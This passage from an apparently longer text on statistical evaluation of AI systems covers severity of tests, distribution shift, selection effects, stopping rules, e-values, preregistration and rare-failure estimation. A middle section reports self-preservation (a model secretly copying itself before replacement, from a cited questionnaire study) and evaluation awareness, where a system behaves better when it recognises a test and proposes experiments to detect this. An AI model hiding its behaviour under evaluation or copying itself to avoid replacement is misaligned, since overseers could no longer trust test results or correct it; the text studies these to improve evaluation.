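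The cleaning method is better at finding right answers marked wrong than wrong answers marked right. If every model gives the same wrong answer as the key, nobody inspects the question. Vendrow and colleagues therefore describe their counts of faulty questions as lower bounds. The undetected faults are the main danger to a claim that a failure rate is low, because they cause failures to be scored as successes. To estimate how common these faults are, a person would have to check a random sample of the questions that every model passed.

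### When use differs from the test

Spanos distinguishes whether a statistical model fits the data from whether it can be used to answer the question of interest, which he calls *substantive adequacy*. Even if 300 independent, perfectly scored trials fit the binomial model exactly, they measure the failure rate on the tasks from which the evaluator drew the sample, and customers may bring different tasks.

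The assistant's failure rate can change when the mix of tasks changes, even if the assistant itself does not. Suppose it fails on 5% of requests about returns and 0.5% of all other requests. If a tenth of requests are about returns, its failure rate is 0.95%. If returns make up 30% of requests after the holidays, the rate rises to 1.85%.

The evaluator can calculate how strongly a clean result from the old mix supports a claim about the new one. In the worst case, the assistant fails only on returns. Returns were a third as common in the old mix, so a failure rate of 1% in the new mix corresponds to 0.33% in the old one. At that rate, the chance of seeing a failure in the original 300 tasks would have been about 63%, so the severity of the claim that $p$ is below 1% falls from 0.95 to 0.63. A clean result on 100 tasks from the new mix would give about the same severity.

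If the mix of tasks differs between test and use, evaluators can record each task's category, estimate a failure rate for each category and weight these rates by how common the categories are in use. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* applies this method to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. The model failed to refuse 2.2% of benchmark prompts about self-harm and 4.9% of those about hate or toxicity. Hate or toxicity was also almost three times as common as self-harm in a collection of real conversations, so the estimated rates are about 1 in 100,000 conversations for self-harm and 7 in 100,000 for hate or toxicity. This calculation assumes that real requests in a category are as hard to refuse as the benchmark's prompts, and the weights can't correct for any difference.

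A system can also have a low overall failure rate and still work badly for one group. If 5% of customers write in Spanish, a random sample of 300 tasks will contain about 15 of their requests. If none of those 15 fail, the upper confidence bound on the failure rate for Spanish requests is still 18%, so the assistant could fail Spanish speakers about 1 time in 6 with little sign of it in the evaluation. The evaluator can draw a separate sample of 300 tasks from this group, but only if they think to check it.

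*Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026) describes how researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology looked for such groups without naming them in advance. They trained thousands of models on data from one setting, such as chest X-rays from one hospital, then searched data from a second setting for cases on which the best models did worst. The models with the best average performance in the first setting could be the worst on 6% to 75% of the new data. Because the researchers searched for cases where the ranking reversed, these percentages show how much poor performance an average can hide and do not estimate how well the models would do for a typical group of patients.

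A new version of the system is a more basic change, since the old trials were not trials of it at all. If the developer replaces the assistant halfway through a clean evaluation of 300 tasks, only the last 150 are evidence about the new version, and the severity of the claim that its failure rate is below 1% is 0.78. Counting the earlier trials as well requires an assumption that the update did no harm, which is usually what the evaluator wants to find out. The evaluator should record the version with every trial and run the tasks again after an update. (Reusing the same tasks is safe only if the developer hasn't tuned the new version to them.)

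### Systems that behave differently in tests

A test can also differ from use in its form. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, criticise evaluations that describe a situation to a language model and ask what it would do. In their example, the evaluator tells the model in a short prompt that a new version will replace it tomorrow, and asks whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent in a real company would instead receive a stream of chat messages, files and emails, including an email that mentions the update in passing. It would have to work out what the email implied, and it could act through software tools instead of choosing between two written answers.

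Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young conclude that answers to such questionnaires are unlikely to represent how agents based on the same models behave. They concede that their arguments and evidence are preliminary and that the question is still open. Testing a claim about an agent requires trials of that agent, although a questionnaire can severely test a claim about how a model answers questionnaires.

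Realistic tasks don't completely solve the problem, because a system may still pick up signs that it is being tested and behave differently as a result. Evaluators call this *evaluation awareness*. The signs might be invented company names, unusually tidy files or a dilemma that seems too neat. Even without a plan to deceive anyone, a system may have learned to be more careful on tasks that look like tests if its training rewarded careful behaviour on them.

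Suppose an assistant fails 1 time in 100 in real use but never fails when it recognises a test, and let $u$ be the share of test tasks that it treats as real. The probability of seeing at least one failure in $n$ test tasks is then

$$1 - (1 - 0.01\,u)^n.$$

If the assistant treats every task as real, this probability is 0.95 for 300 tasks. If it treats only a tenth of them as real, the probability falls to 0.26, and the evaluator needs almost 3,000 tasks to reach 0.95. If it recognises every test, the probability is zero for any number of tasks. A million trials without a failure would then severely test the claim that the assistant rarely fails in tests, but would not test whether it rarely fails with customers.

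More trials help only if the evaluator has an independent reason to think $u$ is well above zero. The clean result is not such a reason, because we would expect it both from a reliable assistant and from an unreliable one that recognises every test. Even if $u$ is 0.1 on average, the tasks that the assistant treats as real may all be easy.

An evaluator can look for the effect directly by changing only the signs of a test. The evaluator could randomly assign half of a set of tasks to a version with obvious signs and the other half to a version with as few as possible. If the failure rate is 1% with the signs and 5% without them, about 400 tasks in each half would be enough to detect the difference with high probability. A difference would show that the rate measured in obvious tests doesn't carry over to tasks with fewer signs. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence that the rate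 does carry over, because the assistant may respond to a sign that the evaluator forgot to remove.

Another experiment is to mix test tasks with real requests and ask the system, or a separate program trained for the purpose, to sort them. If the program sorts them well, the test tasks contain signs that the system could also use. If neither does better than guessing, that is some evidence that the test tasks are hard to tell from real requests, though a system can be sensitive to a difference it doesn't report when asked.

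The most direct evidence comes from actual use. If the evaluator draws 300 requests at random from those the assistant has already answered for customers, and reviewers find no failures, the claim that $p$ is below 1% passes with a severity of 0.95 for use over that period. The assistant could not have recognised these requests as a test, provided that nothing in them revealed which answers the reviewers would later check. However, any failures affect customers. A developer might accept that if the failure is a wrong delivery date, but not if it is an agent emptying a bank account. To reduce the risk, the developer can send copies of live requests to the new assistant and withhold its answers from customers. This works well for single answers but less well for agents, because an agent whose actions have no effect may soon receive signs that its situation isn't real.

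## Selection, repeated testing and stopping rules

A clean result on 300 tasks is weaker evidence if the evaluator had several chances to get one. Suppose the developer builds ten variants of the assistant that answers questions about orders, and every variant in fact fails 1 time in 100. The evaluator runs each on its own random sample of 300 tasks, and the developer announces one that had no failures. A single variant has a 4.9% chance of a clean result, so the chance that at least one of the ten is clean is

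$$1 - (1 - 0.049)^{10} \approx 0.40.$$

The severity of the claim that the chosen variant fails less than 1% of the time is therefore about 0.60, not 0.95, because the developer would have announced whichever variant had a clean result. If the developer had chosen the seventh variant before testing, a clean result for that variant would have given the claim a severity of 0.95, even if the evaluator had also tested the other nine.

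The 0.60 also depends on the variants failing independently. If all ten run on the same 300 tasks and fail on the same ones, they behave like one system, and the chance that at least one is clean stays near 5%. Real variants are probably somewhere in between. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) points out that models trained on the same benchmark often make very similar predictions, so there is less to gain by luck from picking the best one.

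One remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the permitted error probability by the number of attempts. Each of the ten variants then gets 0.5% instead of 5%, and needs 528 clean trials instead of 299. The correction works even if the variants' failures are correlated, because the chance of at least one error is never more than the sum of the chances of each error.

The other remedy is to use the first 300 tasks only to choose a variant, then test that variant on 299 fresh tasks. This takes 3,299 trials, compared with 5,280 if each of the ten variants has to run 528 tasks. The fresh tasks restore the severity of 0.95 because the developer's choice could not have depended on them.

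### Which searches need a correction

Evaluators also search through kinds of failure, much as the drug company's scientists searched through measures of benefit. If they run 300 tasks in each of 20 categories, such as refunds and delivery dates, and the assistant fails 1% of the time in every category, there is a 63% chance that at least one category will show no failures. An evaluator who reports only the categories with no failures has to correct for the search.

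But if the claim is that *all* 20 failure rates are below 1%, and the evaluator accepts it only when every category is clean, the evaluator needs no correction. If the claim is false, at least one category has a rate of 1% or more, and that category has at most a 4.9% chance of a clean result.

Mayo and Cox make a similar distinction. An experimenter who studies several factors at once can interpret each result in the context of its own question. The problem arises when the experimenter discards most of the questions and keeps the one with the most impressive answer.

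They also describe a search that needs no such correction. Investigators compare a criminal's DNA with that of each person in a database until they find a match, using a test that rarely gives a false match or misses a true one. Each person they rule out makes the eventual match stronger evidence, because they already know that somebody left the sample. Engineers who know that the assistant leaked an address can search for the fault in the same way, checking its components one by one, if they have a reliable test for it. An evaluator looking for a clean category, however, doesn't know that a reliable one exists.

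Searching for bad categories produces false alarms in the same way. If the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000 in all 20 categories and each is tested on 300 tasks, there is a 53% chance that at least one category will have two or more failures. The same result in a single category chosen in advance would be good evidence of a higher rate.

### Tuned prompts and the winner's curse

Developers often try many prompts and keep the one with the fewest failures. If ten prompts all have a true failure rate of 2%, and each is tested on its own 300 tasks, the lowest observed rate will average about 0.9%, less than half the true rate. Statisticians call this underestimate the *winner's curse*.

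Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, separate two questions that a developer might ask after searching for a prompt: which prompt did best on the tasks used in the search, and how well a system would do on new tasks if the developer ran the whole search and deployed the prompt it returned. These questions have the same answer only when the developer fixes a single prompt in advance.

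One method freezes a shortlist of prompts, then repeatedly splits a separate pool of tasks in two. It uses one part to weight each prompt and the other to measure the weighted performance, then averages over the splits. In experiments with eleven models, using this method sometimes changed the conclusion about whether a tuned prompt was better than the default.

The weights in their main experiments are nearly equal, however. A prompt with no failures gets only about 1.02 times the weight of one that fails 2% of the time. The estimate therefore describes roughly how a prompt chosen at random from the shortlist would perform, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this may not match the performance of the prompt the search returned. A developer deploying one particular prompt would do better to test it on fresh tasks.

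### Repairing a system and testing it again

The most common form of reuse is to fix the failures a test revealed and then run the same test again. If the assistant mishandles 40 rare kinds of request, each making up 0.05% of the total, its failure rate is 2%. A sample of 300 tasks will reveal between five and six of these kinds on average. If the developer repairs them perfectly and changes nothing else, the rerun will show no failures, but the assistant will still fail on about 1.7% of requests.

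The clean rerun has a severity of zero for the claim that the failure rate is below 1%, because the assistant would have passed it however many other faults remained. The rerun does test whether the repairs worked. On 300 fresh tasks, the repaired assistant would have about a 99% chance of failing at least once.

Developers still need to count attempts when they test on fresh tasks. If an assistant fails exactly 1% of the time and the repairs never help, a developer who keeps drawing new samples of 300 until one has no failures has a 40% chance of getting such a sample within ten rounds. One answer is to halve the permitted error probability with each attempt, starting at 2.5%, so that the total can never exceed 5%. The first attempt then needs 368 trials without a failure, the second 437 and the third 505.

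In theory, developers who keep consulting the same test set will gradually fit their models to its chance features, which is called *adaptive overfitting*. The evidence on how much damage this does is mixed. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) notes that Recht and colleagues built new versions of existing test sets and found lower accuracy on them. Improvements on the old sets had mostly carried over, so reuse was probably not the main cause of the drop. The old scores therefore seem useful for ranking models, but they understated how often the models failed on the new tasks, whatever the cause.

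How much feedback developers get also matters. In controlled attacks on four language-model benchmarks, *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) found that richer feedback widened the gap between submissions' scores on the reused tasks and on held-out ones. With richer feedback, the attacker also more often ranked first on the reused tasks but not on the held-out ones.

A test set can also leak into a model's training data without anyone tuning the model to it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that some base models (models that have had only the first, general stage of training) can reproduce complete questions and reference answers from 20 benchmarks. Giving no credit for the leaked items lowered some models' scores substantially and changed their ranking. If the assistant had memorised the answers to 60 of its 300 tasks, only the other 240 could have revealed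 a failure, and the severity after a clean result would be 0.91.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best documented case of selective reporting in recent AI evaluation concerns Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies could privately test many model variants there and publish only the best score. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release.

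They had no access to the scores of those variants, so they ran an experiment of their own. They submitted two identical copies of a model called Aya-Vision-8B, which received scores of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. (Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which develops the Aya models and competes on the leaderboard.)

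LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlap, so the difference is within the expected noise. This is true, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a company that can publish the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise. The experiment with identical copies isolates that benefit.

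The usual size of the benefit is less certain. The two copies' scores have margins of about 21 points. If those are 95% intervals and the scores are independent, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high on average. LMArena estimates a gain of only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says the gain shrinks toward zero as new votes arrive. It also points out that private testing helps companies find models that really are better, so the 38-point gap between the two larger versions could well be partly real.

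Singh and colleagues recommended that the leaderboard publish every score permanently and limit the number of variants, for example to three at a time. The current rules, set out in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), still let companies test several variants privately. Arena marks the score of a model tested this way as preliminary until enough fresh votes come in after its release. This is a version of the fresh-task remedy, but it is weaker if the earlier votes stay in the average, because new votes then dilute the advantage without removing it.

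### Three failures in 300 trials

The decision to stop an evaluation can change the severity of the test even with only one system and one set of tasks. Suppose the evaluator reports three failures in 300 trials, and the claim is that $p$ is below 2%.

If the evaluator fixed 300 trials in advance, a worse result would have been four or more failures. The probability of that at $p = 0.02$ is 0.851, which is the severity of the claim. If the evaluator instead planned to stop at the third failure, and it came on trial 300, a worse result would have been a third failure before trial 300. This requires at least three failures in the first 299 trials, which has probability 0.939 at $p = 0.02$.

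The whole difference comes from possible evaluations with exactly three failures in the first 299 trials and a success on the 300th, which have a combined probability of 0.087. Under the first plan, they end with three failures in 300 trials, the same as the actual result, so they don't count as worse. Under the second plan, they would have ended earlier, with three failures in fewer trials, so they count as worse.

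The data are the same under both plans, and so is the likelihood ratio between any two failure rates. The *likelihood principle* therefore implies that the stopping rule is irrelevant to the evidence.

In this example the stopping rule raises the severity, but some rules lower it a great deal. Consider an evaluator who wants to show that $p$ is below 1% and will accept the claim after 299 trials without a failure. If there is a failure, the evaluator continues to 473 trials and accepts if there has been at most one failure, then to 628 trials with at most two, and then to 773 with at most three. Each check would give a severity of 0.95 if it were the only one and had been chosen in advance. But an assistant that fails exactly 1% of the time has about a 7.6% chance of passing by the second check and about a 10.7% chance by the fourth. With unlimited further checks of the same kind, it is certain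 to pass eventually.

### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald developed a test in the 1940s that allows a check after every trial and still controls the error probabilities. It compares two hypotheses, here that $p$ is 1% and that $p$ is 0.1%, using a running likelihood ratio that starts at 1. A success is slightly more probable at the lower rate, so the evaluator multiplies the ratio by $0.999/0.99 \approx 1.009$. A failure is one-tenth as probable at the lower rate, so the evaluator multiplies the ratio by 0.1.

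The evaluator stops as soon as the ratio leaves a range set by the two permitted error probabilities, $\alpha$ and $\beta$:

$$\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha} < \text{ratio} < \frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the probability of accepting 0.1% when the rate is 1%, and $\beta$ is the probability of accepting 1% when the rate is 0.1%. If both are 5%, the limits are 1/19 and 19. Wald's limits are approximate because the ratio moves in jumps and can overshoot them. A run without failures reaches the upper limit after 326 trials, while two failures in the first 185 trials take the ratio below the lower limit and end the test.

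Wald's test saves trials because it can stop early when the results are clear. A test with a fixed number of trials needs 628 to distinguish the same two rates with the same error probabilities. Wald's needs roughly 250 on average if the assistant fails 1% of the time, and roughly 410 if it fails 0.1% of the time. An individual run can still take more than 628 trials, and an evaluator who stops before the ratio reaches either limit gets no verdict.

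### E-values and stopping at any time

If the evaluator only wants to reject the hypothesis that $p$ is at least 1%, the lower limit is unnecessary. The same running product can then serve as an *e-value*, a number that can't be negative and whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. After $s$ successes and $f$ failures it is

$$E = \left(\frac{0.999}{0.99}\right)^{s} \times 0.1^{f}.$$

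The evaluator rejects the hypothesis, and so accepts that $p$ is below 1%, if $E$ ever reaches 20. $E$ is like the money held by a gambler who starts with one dollar and repeatedly bets against the hypothesis at fair or unfavourable odds. If the hypothesis is true, the gambler can't expect to make money, so is unlikely to turn one dollar into twenty.

The proof takes two lines. If $p$ is at least 0.01, the expected factor in each trial is at most 1, so the expected value of $E$ is also at most 1 when the evaluator stops:

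$$(1-p)\,\frac{0.999}{0.99} + 0.1\,p \;\le\; 0.999 + 0.001 = 1,$$

$$20 \times P(E \text{ reaches } 20) \;\le\; \text{expected value of } E \text{ at stopping} \;\le\; 1.$$

In the second line, the evaluator stops when $E$ reaches 20, or at some last trial if it hasn't by then. Since the last trial can be as late as we like, the probability that $E$ *ever* reaches 20 is at most 1/20. This is a case of *Ville's inequality*, named after the mathematician Jean Ville.

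The evaluator can therefore check the results after every trial, stop when the money runs out, or add another thousand tasks because the results look promising, and the chance of accepting a false claim remains at most 5%. But the tasks have to be new, because the first line of the proof requires at least a 1% chance of failure in every trial, given everything that has already happened. Repeating a task the assistant is known to pass doesn't meet that condition.

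This freedom requires more trials. A run with no failures needs 332 trials to reach 20, compared with 299 for a fixed-size test. After one failure, the evaluator needs 587 trials in total, compared with 473 for a test planned to allow one failure, because it takes about 254 successes to offset the failure's factor of 0.1.

Another drawback comes from the alternative, 0.1%, that the evaluator used to set the factors. If the assistant's true failure rate is above about 0.39%, $E$ tends to shrink as trials accumulate. An assistant that fails 0.5% of the time satisfies the claim, but $E$ has only about a 51% chance of ever reaching 20. An evaluator who expects a rate near 0.5% can use the factors $0.995/0.99$ and 0.5 instead. $E$ then takes 595 trials to reach 20 if there are no failures, but if the true rate is 0.5%, it will reach 20 eventually, after a little over 1,900 trials on average.

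At the other extreme, an alternative of zero gives the factors $1/0.99$ and 0. The product reaches 20 after 299 clean trials, and a single failure makes acceptance impossible. This is the same as the fixed test for a clean result. The original version needs 33 more trials because it still allows acceptance after a failure.

E-values don't correct for selection. If the developer runs ten variants and announces any whose product reaches 20, the chance of a false announcement can again be far above 5%. Raising the threshold to 200 brings that chance back to at most 5%, but a run without failures then needs 586 trials to reach the threshold.

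### Rubin's argument about preregistration

All these corrections depend on knowing what the evaluator did and what they would have done had the results been different. *Preregistration*, a time-stamped record of the planned hypotheses, methods and analyses, is meant to supply that knowledge. Without it, researchers can bias a result without noticing. *The worst of both worlds* (Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2022) describes how psychologists may choose which outliers to remove or how to define an outcome after seeing how each choice affects the result. It reports similar flexibility in machine learning, where researchers sometimes filter the data in ways that make prediction easier.

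The psychologist Daniël Lakens defends preregistration on the grounds that it lets others evaluate how severe a test was. *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy* (Rubin, 2025) argues that this defense fails for Popper's notion of severity, and for Mayo's if researchers may deviate from their plans.

Popper measured severity as the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis and background knowledge, divided by the probability of the evidence given background knowledge alone. This ratio has no term for how the researcher chose the evidence or the hypothesis. Popper did demand "sincere" attempts at refutation, but Rubin takes this to mean improbable predictions and serious rival theories, both of which other scientists can judge from the published work.

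In Rubin's example, a researcher plans three tests, each with a 5% chance of a type I error, and reports only the one with a significant result. Mayo counts all three tests, so the chance of at least one error is 14% and the minimum severity falls from 0.95 to 0.86. A preregistered plan would reveal this drop. The error rate of the reported claim is still 5% on Rubin's reading of Popper, because the other two tests concerned other hypotheses.

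Mayo replies that a researcher who cherry-picks isn't sincerely trying to find flaws, and that Popper's account leaves it to people's intuitions to catch this. Popper's own terms also allow a reply, because the ratio depends on how one describes the evidence. "This variant was clean" may be improbable given background knowledge, but "the best of ten variants was clean" is much more probable. If the second description already has a probability of 0.8, the ratio can't be higher than 1.25. Readers need the history of the test to know which description is accurate, and a preregistered plan helps provide it.

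Rubin's second argument accepts Mayo's definition. Advocates of preregistration call it "a plan, not a prison" and allow researchers to change an analysis when the data violate its assumptions. But Mayo's error probabilities describe how a procedure would perform over many hypothetical samples. Other samples would have required other changes, so the procedure contains an unknown number of possible tests and, according to Rubin, has an unknown and inflated error rate. Forbidding all changes doesn't help, because the planned test will be invalid for some samples.

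Such changes are common. In studies that Rubin collects from psychology, neuroscience and three other fields, about three quarters of preregistered studies deviated from their plans at least once.

Lakens replies that other researchers can judge whether a deviation made a test more or less severe by asking which other analyses would have been defensible and what they would have shown. Mayo and Cox hold that no correction is needed when researchers change an analysis because the new model fits the data better rather than because it gives a more significant result. Rubin answers that this still leaves out the changes to the analysis that other samples would have required.

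The claim that the error rate must rise is too strong. The 14% figure applies to a researcher who runs three independent tests and reports any success. A researcher who switches tests when an assumption fails runs only one test on each sample, so the overall error rate is an average of each test's error rate on the samples where it is used. If none of these rates exceeds 5%, neither does the average. Rubin is right that researchers often can't verify this condition, especially for changes nobody has thought of yet.

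Evaluators can sometimes avoid the problem by accepting a claim only if it also passes under the original plan. Suppose the scoring program crashes on two of the 300 tasks, and the plan counts unscored answers as failures. The evaluator may have good reasons to leave those two out instead, but can report both results. A false claim is no more likely to pass both analyses than to pass the planned one alone, so this rule can't increase the error probability.

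Corrections that count against a claim are harmless for the same reason. *Form, Not Content?* (İşcan, 2026) used preregistered rules to test whether small models can learn to repair their own code. A method for allocating retries had seemed to gain 6 percentage points, but the gain disappeared when both sides of the comparison were given the same number of attempts. İşcan withdrew the result and kept it on record.

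Rubin himself allows that preregistration helps when researchers know their procedure well enough to treat the plan as fixed, and gives industrial quality control as an example. Counting an assistant's failures on a random sample of requests is closer to quality control than to testing a new psychological theory. An evaluator can write the sample size, the scorer, the stopping rule and the treatment of crashes into a program before the first trial. But a developer could test ten variants in private and preregister only the evaluation of the best, and the time stamp wouldn't show the earlier tests. This selection does no harm if the evaluator draws fresh tasks after the registration and the developer can't abandon the evaluation and register another one when the assistant fails.

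## Testing claims about rare failures

Even with a fixed plan and fresh tasks, an evaluator can't test some claims directly because the failures are too rare. By the rule of three, a clean result supports the claim that $p$ is below $p_1$ with a severity of 0.95 only after about $3/p_1$ independent trials. A popular system, meanwhile, gets so many requests that even a tiny failure rate produces a lot of failures:

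| Failure rate | Clean trials needed to support a lower rate | Expected failures in a billion uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 10 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | 1 |

If a reviewer spent one minute on each answer, checking 3 million answers would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. Even a good system that fails only 1 time in 10 million has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3 million trials. To support the claim that a system will average less than one failure over its whole future use, an evaluator needs about three times as many trials as there will be uses.

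### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Aircraft engineers had this problem decades ago. A common requirement for civil aircraft was fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

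In the same year, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* calculated how long it would take to test a control system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. Such a system runs for 10 billion hours on average before it fails. Seeing one failure would take about 1.1 million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

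They also asked whether testers could save time by repairing bugs and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for a system that rarely gets an input but that testers can run quickly. If it gets one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait is only 16 days. Many AI systems are closer to this case than to an aircraft's controls, since an evaluator can run thousands of separate requests at once. But testers also have to check whether each answer is correct, which Butler and Finelli note often takes longer than producing it.

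Littlewood and Strigini found that a program that has run for some time without failing has an even chance of running for at least as long again, assuming a constant failure rate and an observer with no prior opinion about it. For a median time to failure of a billion hours, the observer would therefore need to see a billion hours without a failure, or about 114,000 years. Their calculation is Bayesian, but a severity calculation gives the same number. After $t$ hours without a failure, the claim that the median time to failure exceeds $t$ passes with a severity of exactly 0.5.

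Littlewood and Strigini found that other kinds of evidence help less than one might hope. For example, if a development method has met the target on all eight of its previous projects, an observer who started out knowing nothing about its success rate should give it only a 90% chance of doing so on the ninth. Repairs also have diminishing returns, because the faults that cause failures most often tend to show up first. In tests of a command-and-control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold.

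In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) made the same argument about driverless cars, using miles driven. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a developer would have to drive the cars 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they cause at most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. This is again the rule of three, since $3/(1.09 \times 10^{-8})$ is about 275 million. Kalra and Paddock found that some claims would require hundreds of billions of miles, and that existing fleets would need tens or even hundreds of years to drive the required distances. They concluded that test-driving alone can't demonstrate safety in terms of deaths and injuries.

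*Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Derek Jones, 2025) reproduces a comment in which Strigini agrees with them and adds that the calculation assumes that neither the car nor how people use it changes. A developer who updates the software every month would therefore need to justify counting miles driven by earlier versions.

### Importance sampling

An evaluator can save trials by running failure-prone tasks more often than they occur in use, and then correcting for this when calculating the failure rate. Statisticians call this *importance sampling*. Let $P(z)$ be the probability of task $z$ in use and $Q(z)$ its probability in the evaluation, and let $f(z)$ be 1 if the system fails on it and 0 otherwise. Each task has the weight $w(z) = P(z)/Q(z)$, and the estimate from $n$ trials is the total weight of the failures divided by $n$:

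$$\hat{p} = \frac{w(z_1)\,f(z_1) + \dots + w(z_n)\,f(z_n)}{n}.$$

If the evaluator runs a task 500 times as often as it occurs in use, each failure on that task counts as 1/500 of a failure. The estimated failure rate is right on average as long as every task the system could fail has some chance of being drawn.

Suppose the assistant that answers questions about orders fails only when a customer changes the delivery address after dispatch. These changes make up 1 in 1,000 requests and the assistant gets 1% of them wrong, so its overall failure rate is 1 in 100,000. An evaluator who draws 10,000 requests at random has a 90% chance of seeing no failures. If the evaluator instead makes half of the 10,000 requests address changes, there will be about 50 failures, each with a weight of $0.001/0.5 = 0.002$, which gives an estimate of $50 \times 0.002/10{,}000$, or 1 in 100,000. Random sampling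 would need about 5 million requests to estimate the rate as precisely.

The evaluator usually doesn't know in advance which tasks are failure-prone. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) used observed failures to find them. They used nine templates for school mathematics problems, each with blanks for names and numbers that gave about 100,000 versions. Their method starts with random versions, finds which values appear in the failures, and makes those values more likely in the next round. After ten rounds, it mixes the resulting distribution with the original one so that every version still has some chance of being sampled.

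Importance sampling works here because the failures were concentrated on certain versions of a problem. In 82% of the model gpt-oss-20b's failures on a problem about juggling balls, the question contained the fraction 2/7. The largest difference was for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, where random sampling needed about 156 times as many trials as importance sampling for an equally narrow confidence interval. The ratio was no more than about 17 for any other combination of model and template, and for the same Gemini model on another template, importance sampling needed almost as many trials as random sampling.

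The 156-fold saving also applies specifically to a system that answers each question 16 times and takes a majority vote. Voting removes occasional errors and leaves consistent ones, which are easier to target. With four votes instead of 16, importance sampling reduced the number of trials needed on the same template by at most about 21%.

Importance sampling revealed differences that an ordinary benchmark would have missed. On one template, all three models were right more than 99.9% of the time, but their estimated failure rates were 0.025%, 0.033% and 0.061%. These rates are well above the 1 in 100,000 that "five nines" refers to. For model-template pairs with no failures, Kim and colleagues used the exact binomial bound instead.

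They had run the models on every version of each problem, so they knew the true rate and could check their intervals against it. They reported only the settings whose intervals contained that rate 98% to 100% of the time. An evaluator working with customers' requests has no complete list of requests to run, so they can't tell which settings produce reliable intervals.

The assistant may also fail on requests the evaluator has hardly tested. Suppose it fails on 1% of address changes and 1 in 100,000 of all other requests, so that its true failure rate is about 2 in 100,000. The 5,000 trials on other requests have a 95% chance of producing no failures, so the evaluator will probably report half the true rate, and the standard error won't reveal the problem. The estimate is still right on average, but only because in the remaining 5% of evaluations, a failure with a weight of about 2 makes it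 roughly 10 times too high.

For a claim that $p$ is *below* some value, this largely cancels the saving. A system that fails on 1 in 10,000 of the other requests has a 61% chance of handling 5,000 of them without a failure, so the evaluation is a poor test of the claim that $p$ is below 1 in 10,000. Testing the other requests more thoroughly with random draws takes about as many trials as importance sampling was supposed to save. Importance sampling still saves trials if there is independent evidence that the other requests are safe. For example, if the failure is a wrong refund, the company's software might allow the assistant to issue refunds only in certain kinds of conversation.

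### Building a small probability from larger ones

*Multilevel splitting* replaces one rare event with a series of more common ones. The evaluator needs a score $s$ that measures how close a trial came to failure, and sets levels $L_1 < L_2 < \dots < L_K$, with failure at the last. With $L_0$ low enough that every trial reaches it, the probability of failure is then

$$P(s \ge L_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} P(s \ge L_k \mid s \ge L_{k-1}).$$

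If a failure is a refund at least $1,000 too high, for instance, the score could be the size of the overpayment. The evaluator runs 1,000 requests and keeps the 100 with the largest overpayments. The evaluator then makes small random changes to these to produce 1,000 new requests, rejecting any change that takes the overpayment below the smallest of those 100. If one request in ten survives each of six rounds, the estimated failure rate is $0.1^6$, or 1 in a million. If the 1,000 requests in each round were independent, the standard error would be about 23% of the estimate. Random sampling would need more than 18 million trials to be as precise.

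The method assumes that near misses lead to failures. If the assistant overpays by $1,000 only when it confuses two currencies, and handles every similar request perfectly, searching from small overpayments to larger ones may never find the fault. The changed requests also have to represent all requests above the current level, not just those similar to the few that survived.

Parulekar and Liu applied splitting to language models in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026). They worked on a problem Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton set out in 2024, which is to estimate how often a particular token (a word or part of a word) is a model's most probable next token on random input, when this very rarely happens. Models with only one to four layers could be run on about 4.3 billion inputs to count how often it happened. The probabilities ranged from 1 in 100,000 to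 1 in a billion.

Splitting is awkward to apply to text because changing one word can alter everything that follows. Parulekar and Liu therefore made their small changes to the model's *activations*, the internal numbers it uses to calculate its output. They fitted a statistical distribution to the activations that ordinary inputs produced, then estimated how often activations drawn from that distribution would lead to the unlikely token.

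Methods that searched through actual inputs often found no examples of the rarest tokens and estimated their probability as zero. Wu and Hilton's older method, which recombines parts of observed activations, avoided this but tended to estimate too high. Splitting was less biased, though its errors varied more from token to token. If overestimates and underestimates were about equally bad, splitting did better on two of the three models and about as well on the third. If underestimates were much worse, Wu and Hilton's method did better because it tended to err on the high side.

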